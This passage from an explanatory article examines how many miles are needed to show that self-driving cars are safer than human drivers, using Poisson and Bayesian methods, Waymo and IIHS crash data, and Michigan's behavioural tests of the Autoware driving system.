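The 20% improvement that Kalra and Paddock consider is modest. Developers hope for much more, and a larger improvement would take fewer miles to show. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years with 100 cars.

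However, their formula for comparing self-driving cars with people is unreliable when the cars are much safer. It uses the normal distribution to approximate the number of deaths, which works well only when the expected number is above about 30. For a car that is 90% safer than people, the formula gives 70 million miles. That cannot be right, because even a car that never killed anyone would need 275 million miles.

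The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, is also accurate for small numbers. The next table uses it with the same limits on the two mistakes. A fleet passes if it has no more deaths than the number in the second column.

| True improvement on the human death rate | Most deaths with which the fleet passes | Miles needed | Years with 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 121 | 12.9 billion | 590 |
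| 50% | 12 | 1.8 billion | 81 |
| 90% | 1 | 435 million | 20 |

Over 1.78 billion miles, human drivers would cause 19.4 deaths on average, and a self-driving car that is twice as safe would cause 9.7. The actual counts would vary by chance, so the regulator needs a pass mark between the two averages. If the pass mark is 12 deaths or fewer, a car that is no better than human drivers has a 5% chance of passing, and the car that is twice as safe has an 82% chance. Over a shorter distance, the two cars' likely results would overlap too much for any pass mark to separate them this well.

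The distance falls by a factor of about 30 from the first row to the last, but 435 million miles is still far too many for a developer to drive before launch. The car that is 90% safer would need only about 6 million miles if safety were measured by reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths.

A regulator could also set a weaker standard. Kalra and Paddock mention a "non-inferiority" test, which only requires showing that the car is at most slightly worse than human drivers. If the regulator tolerated a death rate up to 20% above the human rate, and the car's true rate was 20% below the human rate, the Poisson calculation gives about 3.6 billion miles instead of 12.9 billion. But the regulator would have to explain to the public why it had accepted evidence consistent with a car more dangerous than an average driver.

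### Why only 100 cars?

The number of years in these tables depends on the size of the fleet. In a discussion among safety engineers in 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly. He pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The same fleet would cover 275 million miles in about five months.

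Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking a different question, whether a developer could prove a car safe before it was allowed to operate on a large scale. At that stage, a fleet of 100 is a reasonable guess. Airline regulators face the same problem. They know from past records that most types of large airliner have had few accidents, but when they certify a new type they have to judge whether it will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

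A large commercial fleet can collect the miles needed to show that a self-driving car is safe, but passengers and other road users are exposed to the risk while it does so. The calculation shows that road mileage alone cannot justify launching such a fleet, though it may later show whether the launch was a good decision.

### What the calculation assumes

The formulas apply only to a car that does not change, but Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message in the same discussion, notes that each software update could invalidate the earlier miles, and updates may come every week. Restarting the count after each update would make a long record impossible, but keeping the old miles means assuming that the update made nothing worse, which miles driven before the update cannot show.

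The test miles must also resemble the miles the car will later drive. If a tenth of human driving is in snow, a tenth of the test driving should be too. Kalra and Paddock were considering a car that could drive anywhere a person can. The driverless taxis now in service drive only in certain places and conditions, so they should be compared with people driving on the same roads, at the same times and in the same weather. A fleet that stays on easy streets will look safer than it is if it is compared with a national average. Roads and traffic also change, so a comparison that is fair at first may not stay fair.

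Another assumption is that deaths are independent, which is not quite true because one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead would fix this and barely change the required mileage. Faults shared by a whole fleet are a bigger problem. If one car mishandles a closed road or an unusual storm, all the others nearby may do the same that day. A fleet's record can then look good for a long time because the conditions that trigger a fault have not yet occurred, so 100 million miles driven in one mild year may provide less evidence than 100 million independent miles. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) covers tests that are not independent.

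Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known and fixed. They acknowledged that it is neither, and that allowing for this would require even more miles. The US rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. At 1.02, the rate estimated for the first half of 2026, the failure-free distance would be 294 million miles instead of 275 million. The 2013 rate also includes motorcyclists, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times the average for all vehicles. Leaving them out would lower the human rate and so increase the distance.

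The human crash rate used for comparison must also count each vehicle in a crash, because a fleet's record includes every crash that any of its cars is in. A company would seem worse than it was if the human rate counted each crash only once. Koopman worries more about the opposite error, because companies have a reason to choose a comparison that makes their cars look safer. They might count only crashes for which their car was mostly at fault, or only those that led to a paid insurance claim.

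Most of these problems increase the distance needed or weaken what driving it would show. The 275 million and 11 billion miles are therefore best read as the distances a regulator would need under favourable conditions. Strigini defends the calculation by arguing that if a safety claim would need more miles than anyone has driven even under ideal conditions, it is certainly too strong under real ones.

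### Earlier calculations for aircraft and motorways

Aviation engineers had met the same obstacle more than 20 years earlier. The usual target for the most critical flight software was about a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a flight of up to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for this. A system that just meets the target on ten-hour flights fails on average once in 10 billion hours. One copy on a test bench would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would still need 114 years. Fault-tolerant flight systems were so expensive that a developer could rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

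Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could save time by extrapolating. A program fails less often as programmers fix its bugs, so a statistician can fit a line to the trend and predict when the program will be good enough. In one experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed a handful of bugs. According to the fitted line, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear because the program would fail so rarely by then.

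Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion in the same year by a different method. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief about how reliable a system is, called a prior, and revises it as evidence arrives. An assessor who starts with no knowledge of a system and then sees it run for some time without failing should give it a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. Such an assessor would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the system a 50% chance of completing another billion.

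Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence could make up the difference. If a developer's method has succeeded n times without a failure, an assessor with no other knowledge should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. Mathematical proofs of correctness help, but they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that very strong claims required very strong beliefs before testing, which engineers could seldom justify.

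One proposal is to design the larger system so that no piece of complex software has to be extremely reliable. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so plants also needed separate protection. A self-driving car can have a separate system that brings it to a stop, although stopping is not always safe in traffic.

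In *Die Freigabe des autonomen Fahrens*, a German book chapter on approving self-driving cars for release, Wachenfeld and Winner of the Technical University of Darmstadt worked out a similar problem for motorways. Makers of ordinary cars can run much shorter tests because they mainly have to show that a driver can control the car. An ADS does all the driving itself, so its maker also has to show that it drives safely. German motorways had one fatal crash about every 662 million km, and Wachenfeld and Winner arrived at a test distance of ten times that, or 6.62 billion km (4.1 billion miles). By the Poisson calculation above, a car twice as safe as human drivers would have roughly an even chance of passing such a test. The distance is longer than the 1.8 billion miles in the table, even though the chance of passing is lower, because fatal crashes on motorways are so rare.

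### What prior confidence can add

Kalra and Paddock's method considers only how far a car has driven and the crashes it has had. Strigini and colleagues objected that no developer would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it fairly safe, and that a regulator should be able to consider those reasons. Bayesian statistics allows this, but the assessor must supply a complete prior, with a probability for every possible death rate. Nobody knows enough to do that, so assessors often choose a prior that is mathematically convenient. When the data contain few or no failures, that arbitrary choice can determine the answer.

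*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can justify, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

In their example, the goal is a car 100 times as safe as human drivers, and the test must show with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as they are. If the car has killed nobody, the least favourable prior allows just two possibilities. There is a 90% probability that the car only just meets the goal, and a 10% probability that its death rate is just above the human one, which is the unacceptable rate that is hardest to detect.

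The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour and needs 19 to 1, which is a probability of 95%, so the driving only has to multiply the odds by 2.1. Each mile without a death raises the odds a little, because it is slightly more likely if the car is good than if it is bad. The odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million such miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

An assessor who is only 10% confident beforehand starts with odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million test miles. By the same formula, someone who is 50% confident needs 273 million, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, and someone who is already 95% confident needs no test miles.

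This is an improvement because it makes the assessor's beliefs explicit and keeps unstated optimism out of the calculation. But in the favourable case, nearly all of the final confidence comes from the assessor's initial 90%. The driving adds little because a car exactly as deadly as the average human driver would still have a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without killing anyone. Anyone who doubts the 90% therefore has little reason to be persuaded by those miles.

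Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from a simple safety system, separate from the car's machine-learning software, that can stop the car safely. Engineers could check such a system by conventional methods and use records of similar systems to see how often those checks had missed a fault. Simulated driving could add to the confidence. This is plausible for failures the safety system can detect, such as a dead sensor, but less so when the car's software misinterprets sensor data, because a simple system may not detect the error. They acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to justify such strong beliefs. Their method also cannot support a claim stronger than the original goal, however far the car drives.

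### After a death or an update

A single death changes the results so much that an assessor who was confident in the car can need more miles than one who had no opinion. Zhao and colleagues considered the claim that the car's death rate is at most 0.412 per 100 million miles, about 62% below the human rate. If one person has died, an assessor with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, needs 1.15 billion miles to support this claim. The assessor who was 90% confident that the car met its goal needs 3.88 billion. Under the least favourable prior, a car that meets the goal is now practically perfect and would almost never kill anyone, so even one death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it.

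An extension of the method covers updates and moves between cities. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles and its developer releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one, the old version's record counts in full and no new miles are needed. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the original version needed.

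This result seems absurd, because the old version's record ought to help. It arises because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its goal but is only 80% confident that the new one is no worse, and has no separate opinion about the new one. Zhao and colleagues advise comparing the result here with a fresh assessment rather than simply discarding the old evidence. For a developer, good evidence about an update, such as results from repeating old tests on the new software, may be more useful than another 100 million miles of driving.

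### Measuring something more common than deaths

Developers who test with a safety driver record "disengagements", the occasions when the driver takes over or the car hands over control. These happen more often than deaths and have become less frequent over the years. Zhao and colleagues argue that this trend is useful for planning more tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. A nervous driver may take over unnecessarily, and an inattentive one may miss a danger that the car escapes by luck. As the cars improve, drivers may trust them more and watch them less, so the count could fall partly because supervision is getting worse. Rewarding companies for a low count would also encourage their drivers to wait too long before taking over.

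Another weakness of a falling trend is that it describes past versions, and the latest version may not follow it. The bug counts that Butler and Finelli examined have the same weakness. If the newest update has made the car more dangerous, the prediction will not change until the failures begin.

More detailed records would help. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers software that watches an automated driving system and decides whether to intervene. This software can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by doing nothing when there is, and a log that records only that it failed does not distinguish the two. The paper shows that claims based on such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when an assessor makes cautious assumptions about the missing details. Even a detailed log can't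 record what would have happened if the car had not braked, so someone has to reconstruct it.

### Approving a fleet in stages

Kalra and Paddock recommended combining driving with other methods, including simulation and tests of behaviour. They expected some uncertainty to remain even with these methods, but did not conclude that regulators should wait for 11 billion miles of driving. They suggested pilot studies before widespread use, and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

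Salako and Muhammad describe a statistical version of this idea, which Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". At first, the developer only has to show that a small fleet will probably have no serious failure over the next limited period, not that a large fleet will be safe for decades. If that period passes safely, the miles driven support a prediction for a longer period or a larger fleet. This way, few people are exposed to the risk while the evidence is weakest.

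The approach still depends on the confidence the developer can justify at the first step, and on stopping the expansion when the results are bad. It also exposes the first passengers, and everyone who shares the road with them, to a risk that nobody has yet measured. Strigini points out that another RAND report favoured adopting self-driving cars before anyone could prove them safe enough, to make roads safer sooner. Whether it is fair to put today's road users at risk for the benefit of later ones is an ethical question that mileage data cannot settle.

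## What have the driverless miles driven so far shown?

Waymo has put its cars on the road in stages, much as Kalra and Paddock advised. The company grew out of the Google project whose Prius took the Nevada test. According to IIHS, it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. It later added Atlanta. In its latest figures, released on 24 September, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in these five areas by the end of June 2026.

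Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first three rows of this table follow from the percentages and differences it publishes:

| Type of crash | Predicted for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
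| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's column includes crashes that other people caused. An injury to anyone in the crash counts, including people outside the Waymo.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The middle column is an estimate, and every percentage depends on it. Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic data for the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, which leaves out freeways, and it counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes.

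Crash rates also vary within a county and are generally higher in dense districts. Waymo therefore divides the map into small cells and gives the most weight to the human crash rate in the cells where its cars drive most.

The last step corrects for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by nearly half, to 3.77 per million miles. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries. If some of those crashes also go unreported, those comparisons slightly understate Waymo's advantage.

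The benchmark varies far more between cities than Waymo's own crash rate does:

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
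| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |

Waymo's cars crash slightly more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but their improvement over human drivers looks much larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high. That benchmark may well be right, since San Francisco is harder to drive in. If it were as low as the Los Angeles benchmark, though, the reduction in San Francisco would be 73%. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the reduction in any one city.

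### The crashes that remain

In a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo's researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues sorted crashes into eleven types. The biggest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The newer data show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type for Waymo where human drivers would have had 404. Waymo also had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, in which a driver typically runs off the road or hits a fixed object, compared with a predicted 72 for human drivers.

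Front-to-rear crashes fell much less, from 169 to 88, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, though it can make such a crash more likely by braking unexpectedly. If Waymo's cars do this, the effect is too small to raise their rate of these crashes to that of human drivers. Some rarer types of crash are still too few to show whether Waymo does better than human drivers. For example, its cars were in 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with a predicted 13, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

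### Why this distance is enough for serious injuries

The human benchmark is slightly more than 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or about 58 over 271.3 million miles. Because of chance, human drivers covering that distance would have between 43 and 73 such crashes about 95% of the time. Waymo had 3, and under the Poisson distribution, the probability that average human drivers would have 3 or fewer is less than one in a billion billion.

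The 95% interval around a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 15% of the human rate. The best single estimate is 95% fewer, but it is safer to claim at least 85% fewer.

The required distance is so much shorter than Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles because serious crashes are about 20 times as common as deaths, and because the gap between Waymo's record and the benchmark is much wider than the 20% they considered. If Waymo's cars were only 20% safer than the benchmark, they would have had about 46 serious crashes, and human drivers would do that well by luck about one time in fifteen. Reliably showing a 20% improvement would take about 660 million miles. But by the rule of three, 14 million miles without a serious crash are enough to show that a car beats this benchmark, and a car with Waymo's present record would have an 85% chance of driving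 that far without one.

A record of no serious crashes is weak evidence of safety when typical drivers would have had few. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash, where typical drivers would have had 1.2 on average. By the same arithmetic, typical drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time. Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in Los Angeles by the end of June either, but Waymo has since reported one there with alleged serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The Machine Record lists another in Atlanta.

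### Deaths

*Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, by the Texas injury lawyer Reyes (2026), lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026. Waymo's figures cover five areas through the end of June, and two of the crashes happened within those limits. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit the rider. The third crash happened in Dallas in August 2026, outside the areas and after the period that the figures cover.

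Waymo has worked out a local benchmark for fatal crashes but does not yet report a comparison with it, because Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The national average of one fatal crash per 91 million miles gives a rough estimate of 3 in 271.3 million miles. The number for a fleet should be higher, because the comparison has to count each vehicle in a crash. US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, but fatal ones involve fewer, since many are single cars leaving the road, so a fair prediction is between 3 and 5. Even this range is uncertain, because city streets have lower speeds but more people on foot than the national network.

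Waymo's cars have been in two fatal crashes, where average drivers would have been in an estimated 3 to 5. These numbers are weak evidence either way, because average drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes 42% of the time if the correct estimate is 3, and 12% of the time if it is 5. Waymo's fatal crash rate may be far below the human rate, about the same, or somewhat above it.

Waymo's total is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. By the same reasoning, a fleet would need about 578 million miles after two deaths and about 711 million after three.

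Neither crash appears to have been the Waymo car's fault. Leaving both out would give a record of no deaths and, by the rule of three, an upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about the overall human rate. But a fair comparison would also leave out the deaths that human drivers were involved in without causing. That would lower the human rate, and Waymo would again have too few miles to show that its cars match it.

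Even if Waymo has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, the few cases so far do not fit well with a similar reduction in fatal ones. Waymo counts three crashes as serious or worse, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, so the two fatal crashes are probably among them. Fewer than one in ten of the 58 such crashes predicted for human drivers would be fatal. If Waymo had cut fatal crashes by 95%, the chance of its being in two or more by now would be only 1% to 3%.

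A likely explanation is that a careful car avoids causing crashes but can still be caught in those that other people cause, such as when a speeding driver hits a queue at a traffic light. Some of these are very violent. Waymo's simulations are consistent with this. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's cars probably do reduce deaths, because they don't speed or drive drunk, but the miles driven so far have not shown that they do.

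### The IIHS count

In July 2026 IIHS published a study, led by Eric Teoh, that used the reports companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, a 2021 rule on crashes involving automated driving. The study therefore did not rely on Waymo's selection of crashes. The reports covered 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles.

Hundreds of the reports were duplicates. In others, the automation was switched off, the car was not on a public road, or there had been no real crash. Removing these left 736 crashes, many of them trivial, because until 2025 the rules required a report even when a car scraped its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these crashes to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, but generally not if someone complained of pain and then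 left the scene.

Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 68% lower, though allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be between about 60% and 76%. Its rate was 81% lower for crashes with injuries and 85% lower for single-vehicle crashes.

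The injury result is almost the same as Waymo's 82%, although IIHS sorted the crashes itself. The figure for all police-reportable crashes is lower because Waymo's advantage seems to grow with the severity of the crash. In an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found 55% fewer police-reported crashes but 80% fewer crashes with injuries, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

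The results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest reduction in injuries. The two San Francisco results must differ partly because they cover different kinds of crash in different years, and the benchmark, which matters most in that city, may also contribute. In Austin, Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers, but they had only just started driving there and the sample was small. Waymo's newer figures for Austin, based on 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

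IIHS criticized the reporting system more than the cars. Companies must report crashes, but not how many miles they drive or how many of those miles had a person at the wheel. IIHS president David Harkey said the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". If researchers must sort hundreds of reports by hand for each evaluation, a regulator will learn that safety is deteriorating long after the decline begins.

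### Objections to the comparison

Waymo employees chose the methods and did most of the published analysis. They have published the mileage and a list of the crashes they counted so that others can repeat the calculation, and journals have peer-reviewed the methods. A company also takes a legal risk if it hides a crash it must report. The mileage figures come from Waymo, which reports them voluntarily, but if there were no real reduction, Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold to show one of 82%.

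Some decisions about individual crashes could still favour Waymo. It counts a crash as serious only after obtaining a police report that classifies it that way, and it marks the others as unknown. Reyes found four Waymo crashes between June 2025 and July 2026 that the federal file labels as serious, with someone taken to hospital. Adding all four would raise the count from 3 to 7, which is still 88% fewer than the predicted 58, and at least 75% fewer after allowing for chance.

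Insurance claims provide a separate check, because other people file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with people driving newer cars with modern safety features, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so its advantage does not come mainly from new vehicles. This study was not independent either, and liability claims leave out most crashes for which nobody blames Waymo.

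Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A regulator might reasonably expect a machine to match a sober, attentive driver instead. Waymo says it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober people drive. For serious injuries the choice hardly matters, because Waymo's rate would still be significantly lower unless attentive drivers had about 85% fewer serious crashes than average ones.

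Professional drivers may be a better comparison for a driverless taxi. Waymo says there is too little public data on them, but *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber trips in San Francisco. It compared these trips with only about a million driverless miles from Waymo, too few for a firm conclusion.

*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. This lowers the injury figures slightly, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. It cannot explain most of the reduction, since airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes that deploy an airbag are also down by 82%. Nor does it explain the 93% drop in injuries to pedestrians. Empty miles matter more for the city as a whole. If a taxi drives two miles for every mile it carries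 someone, its injury crashes per passenger-carrying mile are about 64% below the benchmark rather than 82%.

The 271 million miles combine many versions of the hardware and software, and no version has a long record of its own. But the results have held up as the cars changed. Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes after 170 million miles. Subtracting the March 2026 totals from the June totals gives roughly 160 predicted injury crashes and 30 actual ones for the latest three months, again around 80% fewer.

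Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week and has two or three injury crashes in that distance. If a software update doubled that rate, the change would probably be clear after a month. Serious crashes are so rare that a doubling would take about four years to show. Waymo accepts that its mileage record cannot be used to approve new software. It relies on a safety case for that, and uses the record afterwards to check whether its judgement was sound.

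Waymo's results so far are evidence about city streets in mild climates. The company has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison with human drivers, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand, as Quartz (2026) reported. These limits don't make the comparison unfair, because the human benchmark comes from similar roads in the same counties. However, the comparison doesn't account for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, and the available traffic data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the hours its taxis work.

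### What other operators disclose

Nobody can make this comparison for the other companies. Anyone operating an ADS on US roads has to report crashes to NHTSA, but IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, a rival that has since closed, and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Without the mileage, nobody can tell from those counts whether either was safer than Waymo or human drivers. By Reyes' count, the federal file for June 2025 to July 2026 contains 1,434 crashes, 1,200 of them involving Waymo cars. Waymo may have the most crashes simply because it drives the most, so the count alone can't establish that it is the most dangerous operator.

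California is a partial exception, because its utilities commission collects mileage from driverless taxi services. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* used that data to compare Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco, and Cruise's driverless cars had the higher crash rate. The samples were small, but the difference is a reason not to treat Waymo's record as evidence about self-driving cars in general.

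Tesla, which runs robotaxis in Austin, has published crash rates for years, but mainly for driver assistance that a person supervises. Those rates reflect how the system and the person perform together, so they are little help in judging how the car would do alone. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) notes that researchers must rely on the manufacturer for such figures, because police records do not show whether the automation was on and the US federal data lack mileage. Baidu runs its driverless taxis mainly in China, where NHTSA's order does not apply, so the federal data do not include their crashes there.

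*Where ADS Crashes Differ* does not need the missing mileage because it compares the mix of crash types, for all the companies that report to NHTSA, with the mix for human drivers. If a fleet avoids intersection crashes especially well, they will make up a smaller share of its crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The results agree with Waymo's own analysis by crash type. But a company whose cars crashed twice as often in every kind of situation would have the same mix, so the method cannot show whether a fleet is safe. To determine that, NHTSA would have to require companies to report their driverless miles along with their crashes.

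## What happens when a licence test and a crash-rate test are actually built?

A company can build a road record like Waymo's only by driving its cars on public roads, so a regulator that wants evidence earlier needs a test. Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan has built two. One is a licence-style test of the kind Liu wants US regulators to adopt. The other estimates how often a car would crash, using simulated traffic where dangerous moments are far more common than on real roads.

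Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe both tests and try them on Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 ADS. They call the licence-style test the Driver Licensing Test and the crash-rate test the Driving Intelligence Test. In October 2026 the group published a revised version in two parts and renamed the Driver Licensing Test the Behavioral Competency Test. In both tests, the testers put the ADS in traffic and watch what it does, without using any knowledge of its software. The ODD for the trials was city driving by day, in sunny or cloudy weather, on roads with a 30 mph limit.

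### From recorded driving to test cases

The licence-style test covers 14 situations, such as following another car, turning left across traffic, joining a roundabout and meeting a pedestrian who steps into the road. The types of crash they represent made up 63% of all crashes reported in the county around Ann Arbor in 2021, according to the 2026 version, or 71.5% according to the 2025 version. The group chose the 14 situations to demonstrate the method on a limited budget and does not claim that they are enough for city driving.

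To make test cases for the cut-in, for example, in which another car pulls into the lane just ahead, the group first checked which distances and speeds occur in real traffic. It used 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic. The tester cannot set the self-driving car's speed, because the ADS controls it. The group therefore defines each case by how far ahead the other car is when it starts to move sideways and by the difference in speed between the two cars. Once the other car starts to move sideways, it follows a fixed path at constant speed and does not react to the self-driving car.

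The group then calculates how hard the ADS must brake to avoid a crash. In the simplest version, a car closing at v metres per second on another car d metres ahead must brake at v²/2d metres per second squared (m/s²) or more. A car closing at 4 metres per second (about 9 mph) must brake at 0.8 m/s² if the gap is 10 metres, 2 m/s² if it is 4 metres, and 5.3 m/s² if it is 1.5 metres. At 1 metre it would need 8 m/s², which is more than its tyres can manage on a dry road.

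The group grades each case by comparing the braking it needs with what human drivers did in the recorded cut-ins. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, give these boundaries:

| Grade | Braking needed (m/s²) | Recorded drivers who braked this hard |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 0.27 | More than 80% |
| Low risk | 0.27 to 1.96 | 10% to 80% |
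| Medium risk | 1.96 to 4.41 | 1% to 10% |
| High risk | 4.41 to 7.06 | Under 1% |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 | Beyond the grip of the tyres |

The group drops the trivial and infeasible cases and spreads the test cases over the other three grades, placing them most densely in the high-risk one. This produced 46 cut-in cases in 2025 and 36 in 2026. Most other situations go through a similar process. In a turn, for example, the ADS may be able to avoid a crash by accelerating, so the group grades that option too. The boundaries for roundabouts come from recordings made in Germany.

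The ADS drives every case three times because it may not behave the same way each time. A collision in any run fails the case, and one failed case fails both its situation and the whole test.

### Autoware's results

Autoware failed. It passed 6 of the 14 situations in 2025 and 6 of 14 in 2026. (The introduction to the 2025 version says eight, but its results table and abstract say six.) Both times it passed at following another car, stopping for a pedestrian at a marked crossing, dealing with a stopped car that partly blocked its lane, and responding to a traffic light. In the other ten situations it did as follows:

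| Situation | 2025: cases failed | 2026: runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 14 of 46 (30%) | 0 of 108 |
| A car in the next lane drifts over | 7 of 46 (15%) | 0 of 108 |
| An oncoming car drifts over | 51 of 51 (100%) | 109 of 153 (71%) |
| Another car turns left in front of it | 21 of 57 (37%) | 165 of 297 (56%) |
| It turns left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 7 of 273 (3%) |
| Another car turns right in front of it | 39 of 72 (54%) | 6 of 216 (3%) |
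| It turns right | 11 of 37 (30%) | 36 of 111 (32%) |
| A pedestrian steps out away from a crossing | 26 of 33 (79%) | 78 of 99 (79%) |
| It joins a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 8 of 120 (7%) |
| Another car joins the roundabout it is on | 55 of 74 (74%) | 102 of 222 (46%) |

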